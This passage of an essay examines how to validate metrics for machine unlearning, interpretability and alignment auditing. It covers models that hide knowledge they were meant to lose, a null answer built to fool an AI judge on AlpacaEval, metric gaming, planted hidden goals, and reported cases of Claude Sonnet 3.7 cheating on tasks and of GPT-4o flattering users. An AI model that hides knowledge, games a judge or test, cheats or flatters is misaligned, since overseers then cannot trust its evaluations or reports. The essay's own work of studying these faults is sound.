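The comparison covers one dataset and models with 1 billion parameters, and its authors designed the winning metric. The score also needs a reference model trained without the data, and developers often don't have one. B_l alone ranked the 150 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it gives no fixed point at which the knowledge counts as gone.

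### Why Truth Ratio does well on one test and badly on the other

Truth Ratio compares the probability a model gives to a correct answer, p_c, with the probability it gives to a similar wrong answer, p_w:

Truth Ratio = p_c / (p_c + p_w).

If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.05, the ratio is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. A model with no knowledge of the author should give the two names about equal probability, so its ratio should be near 0.5. Both answers use nearly the same sentence, so the wording has little effect on the ratio. The ratio therefore avoids ROUGE's main fault, which probably explains why it separates the two groups of known-truth models so well.

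But the ratio depends only on output probabilities. An unlearning method can lower it to 0.5 by making the correct answer less likely at the last step, while earlier layers still hold the fact. A short round of retraining can then restore the answer. None of the 60 known-truth models was built to suppress a fact it still held, so testing them could not reveal this weakness.

The retraining results fit this explanation. In the first study, where the formula penalises a model only for gaining more than the reference model, Truth Ratio scored 0.43. Lee and colleagues use a formula that penalises a difference in either direction:

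R = 1 − |Δ_unl − Δ_ref| / (|Δ_unl| + |Δ_ref|).

If a single model scored 0.234 and both changes were in the same direction, one change would be about 7.5 times as large as the other. The published figure is an average over many models, so this ratio gives only a sense of scale.

### Models that handle images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text. It tested 13 metrics on versions of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5. The table compares results for metrics that appear in more than one of the studies.

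| Metric | Dorna and colleagues: separation | Retraining | Lee and colleagues: separation | Retraining | Chen, He and colleagues: separation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.947 | 0.234 | 0.814 | 0.992 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.722 | 0.203 | 0.870 | 0.964 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.816 | 0.642 | 0.924 | 0.789 |
| Min-K (a test for training data) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.907 | 0.532 | 0.816 | 0.555 |
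| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.891 | 0.770 | not tested | not tested |

The two text studies largely agree, but the image study contradicts some of their conclusions. Truth Ratio separates the image models less well than ROUGE does, yet has the best retraining score of all 13 metrics. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranks first overall. The studies differ in their models, data and training, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. A developer can't assume that a metric validated in one setting will work in another.

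The image study also scored ten unlearning methods with a composite called Forget Quality, based partly on held-out material about the same targets. A model that had learned the material scored 0.687, and a model that had never seen it scored 0.696. The ten methods ranged from 0.684 to 0.781. A composite that barely distinguishes these two models cannot measure how much knowledge a method removed. One method scored 0.774 but reduced the model's general usefulness from 0.421 to 0.066, so damage to the model can also raise the composite.

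### Giving the metric something that should fail

A control experiment applies a metric to something that lacks the property the metric should detect. If the control scores well, a good score elsewhere is weak evidence of the property. The thirty models that never learned the TOFU facts are such controls, but researchers can often make simpler ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a language model's internal activity. A probe's accuracy at identifying nouns and verbs was supposed to show that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. The language model, ELMo, could not have learned the labels because they were invented after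 it was trained, so success would have to come from the probe.

A common type of probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe depends much less on memorising words. On a second task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, one neural network scored higher on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

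These accuracies came from development sentences that the probes had not trained on. Testing on new sentences did not rule out memorization, because most of their words had appeared in training with the same random labels. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not reliably prevent it.

Later work accepted the need for controls but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so that accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the model's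 help, which does not require tuning the probe against a control. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives control tasks their own section.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) made a control for chatbot rankings in which an AI judge compares answers. Their "null model" gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also matched or beat the best real models on Arena-Hard-Auto, with a score of 83.0, and on MT-Bench, with 9.55 out of 10.

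The researchers designed the answer to confuse the judge and refined it on a separate public set of questions, treating the benchmark's own questions as private. It still worked on the benchmark's questions because the fault was in the judging. Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time, so the judge did not reward every irrelevant answer. The experiment shows that someone could manipulate the rankings, not that ordinary rankings were wrong. Zheng and colleagues called for defences against cheating, but the problem persists in milder forms, such as the prompt Wahi described that used a judge's preferred vocabulary.

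The third control concerns sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as combinations of a few features from a very large set. To score a feature, one language model writes an explanation of when the feature is active, and another uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for trained language models and for copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for models with billions of parameters, although a gap remained in small models. When the researchers replaced a trained model's consistent word representations with random noise, scores fell close to chance.

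The explanations for the random networks may have been right. Many of the networks' features responded to one word or a few words, and "active on this word" is an accurate explanation of such a feature. The score may fairly measure whether someone can explain a feature and still give little evidence that the model learned anything complex. Fresh examples would not remove the problem, because a feature that responds to one word will also respond to it in new text.

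Heap and colleagues recommended routine comparisons with randomized models, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* examines whether the method beats random baselines. The score is still in use. *Sparse Transformer (2026)*, from October, computes it on 20 held-out examples per neuron and reports 0.866 for its new design, against 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. This supports the claim that the new design's neurons are easier to explain, but it doesn't establish what they have learned.

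### A model that never learned and a model that hides

A metric can separate models that know a fact from models that never learned it, yet fail on models that hide it. Suppose it passes 95% of models that lack the knowledge, 5% of models that show it and 90% of models that hide it. A developer tests 100 unlearned models, of which 20 have lost the knowledge, 20 still show it and 60 hide it. The metric passes 19, 1 and 54 of these, so only 19 of the 74 models that pass (26%) have lost the knowledge. A developer who had tested the metric only on models that lack the knowledge and models that show it would expect it to pass 5% of the 80 models that still have the knowledge, or 4 models. They would then estimate that 19 of 23 passing models (83%) had lost it.

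Researchers can expand the test to include models that hide knowledge, like the one Deeb and Roger built with invented birthdays. But such models hide knowledge in the way their builders chose, and an unlearning method may hide it in a different way. Dorna and colleagues expect that researchers will need new adversarial models as metrics improve.

Known-truth models may also differ from real cases in important ways. The TOFU facts, for instance, come from fine-tuning rather than from a model's original training. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks may not reflect realistic learning or unlearning. Training a large model twice, once with a subject in the data and once without it, would be a better test but is usually too expensive.

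Developers can also game a better metric once they start selecting for it. The Unlearning Depth Score counts knowledge as erased if the full model can't use numbers borrowed from the unlearned model. A method tuned to raise the score might therefore learn to store facts in a form that only the unlearned model can read. Nobody has shown this happening, but selection has begun on a small scale. After Lee and colleagues added the score to their criteria for choosing settings, the version they chose of one method scored 0.199 higher. They also suggest that the score's stability lets developers skip some tests after quantization and retraining. That may be reasonable while nobody is optimizing the score, but once developers do, those tests would be the best way to check whether the score still works.

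### Where the checking can stop

Testing a metric produces another number, which also needs checking. The area under the curve is a proxy for how well a metric will work on real unlearned models, and it can be a poor one for any of the reasons above. If researchers check it with a further measure, that measure needs checking too. This looks like an infinite regress, in which no metric is ever trustworthy because each depends on another.

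The regress can stop at a fact that researchers know without using a metric. They invented the authors described in TOFU and left them out of the training data for thirty of the models, so they know those models lack the TOFU facts. They may still doubt that these models resemble the ones they care about, but they can investigate that by building more realistic models.

A demonstration can show that a model has certain knowledge, but not that the model lacks it. If a tester recovers facts from the model that nobody could guess and that the test did not supply, the model had the knowledge, whatever its score.

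Researchers can also use several imperfect metrics with different faults. Repeated sentence wording can distort ROUGE scores, changes at the output can distort Truth Ratio, and an unreadable internal format could distort the Unlearning Depth Score. A model that retains the knowledge would have to distort each metric in a different way to pass all three. This is less likely to happen by chance, but more likely if developers optimize all three together.

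These methods work less well for alignment than for knowledge. A developer can leave documents about an author out of the training data, but can't leave out deception in the same way. If a developer trains a model to have a hidden goal, someone must still check that it acquired the goal and not just a habit of talking about it, so even the supposed truth about the model depends partly on measurement.

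### Should numbers drive alignment auditing?

Alignment auditing means investigating a model for hidden goals and other worrying tendencies. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a way to measure progress in the field. Researchers would plant problems in models, have AI agents investigate the models, and record how often the agents find the problems. A new auditing tool would count as progress if it raised the agents' success rate on a standard set of models.

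Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that alignment lacks the agreed measures that guide other parts of machine learning. He says newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and a few influential people set the direction. His team had already compared agents with different tools and found that tools for searching the training data and for examining a model's internals seemed to help most.

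In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that major scientific advances bring new concepts, and that nobody can specify in advance which problems those concepts will solve. He considered a bad metric worse than none, and thought a metric chosen too early would steer junior researchers towards optimizing someone else's proxy instead of trying to understand misalignment.

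Marks agreed about bad metrics but thought critics should judge his particular proposal on its merits. He argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. For example, physicists in 1945 proved their understanding of the atom with an explosion far larger for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

The unlearning results give each side some support. Tests on known-truth models showed that ROUGE often ranks models wrongly, which more ROUGE scores would not have revealed. But Truth Ratio looked excellent on those models and poor after retraining, and the pattern changed again for models that handle images. Researchers who judged metrics by separation alone would have spent their effort on the wrong target.

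Fabien Roger took a position between the two. He thinks most of the value lies in building good test models, and he expects a technique to succeed either almost always or almost never on each one. He therefore cares much less about a tool that raises an agent's success from 50% to 60% than about one that obviously helps a lot. Large effects are also safer evidence when the metric is flawed, because a ten-point error could explain the entire gain from 50% to 60%.

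Good test models are hard to make. Marks estimates that his team's main one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, though he guesses that another would now take 1.5 to 3 months. Ryan Greenblatt warned that current models are often bad at concealing their aims, so questioning them works well. He doesn't expect questioning to work on the systems that worry him most, and improvements measured on today's test models may not carry over to those systems.

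Marks's team had only one suitable test model for some of its work and used it both to develop the agents and to evaluate them, which he calls "a massive no-no". Testing them on held-out planted problems, which their developers had never seen, would show whether the agents had been fitted to that one model, but not whether they could find problems that nobody had planted. To test that, Marks suggests using faults that came to light after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on tasks, or the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. A list of such faults can show whether an audit would have caught them, but it omits any that users never noticed.
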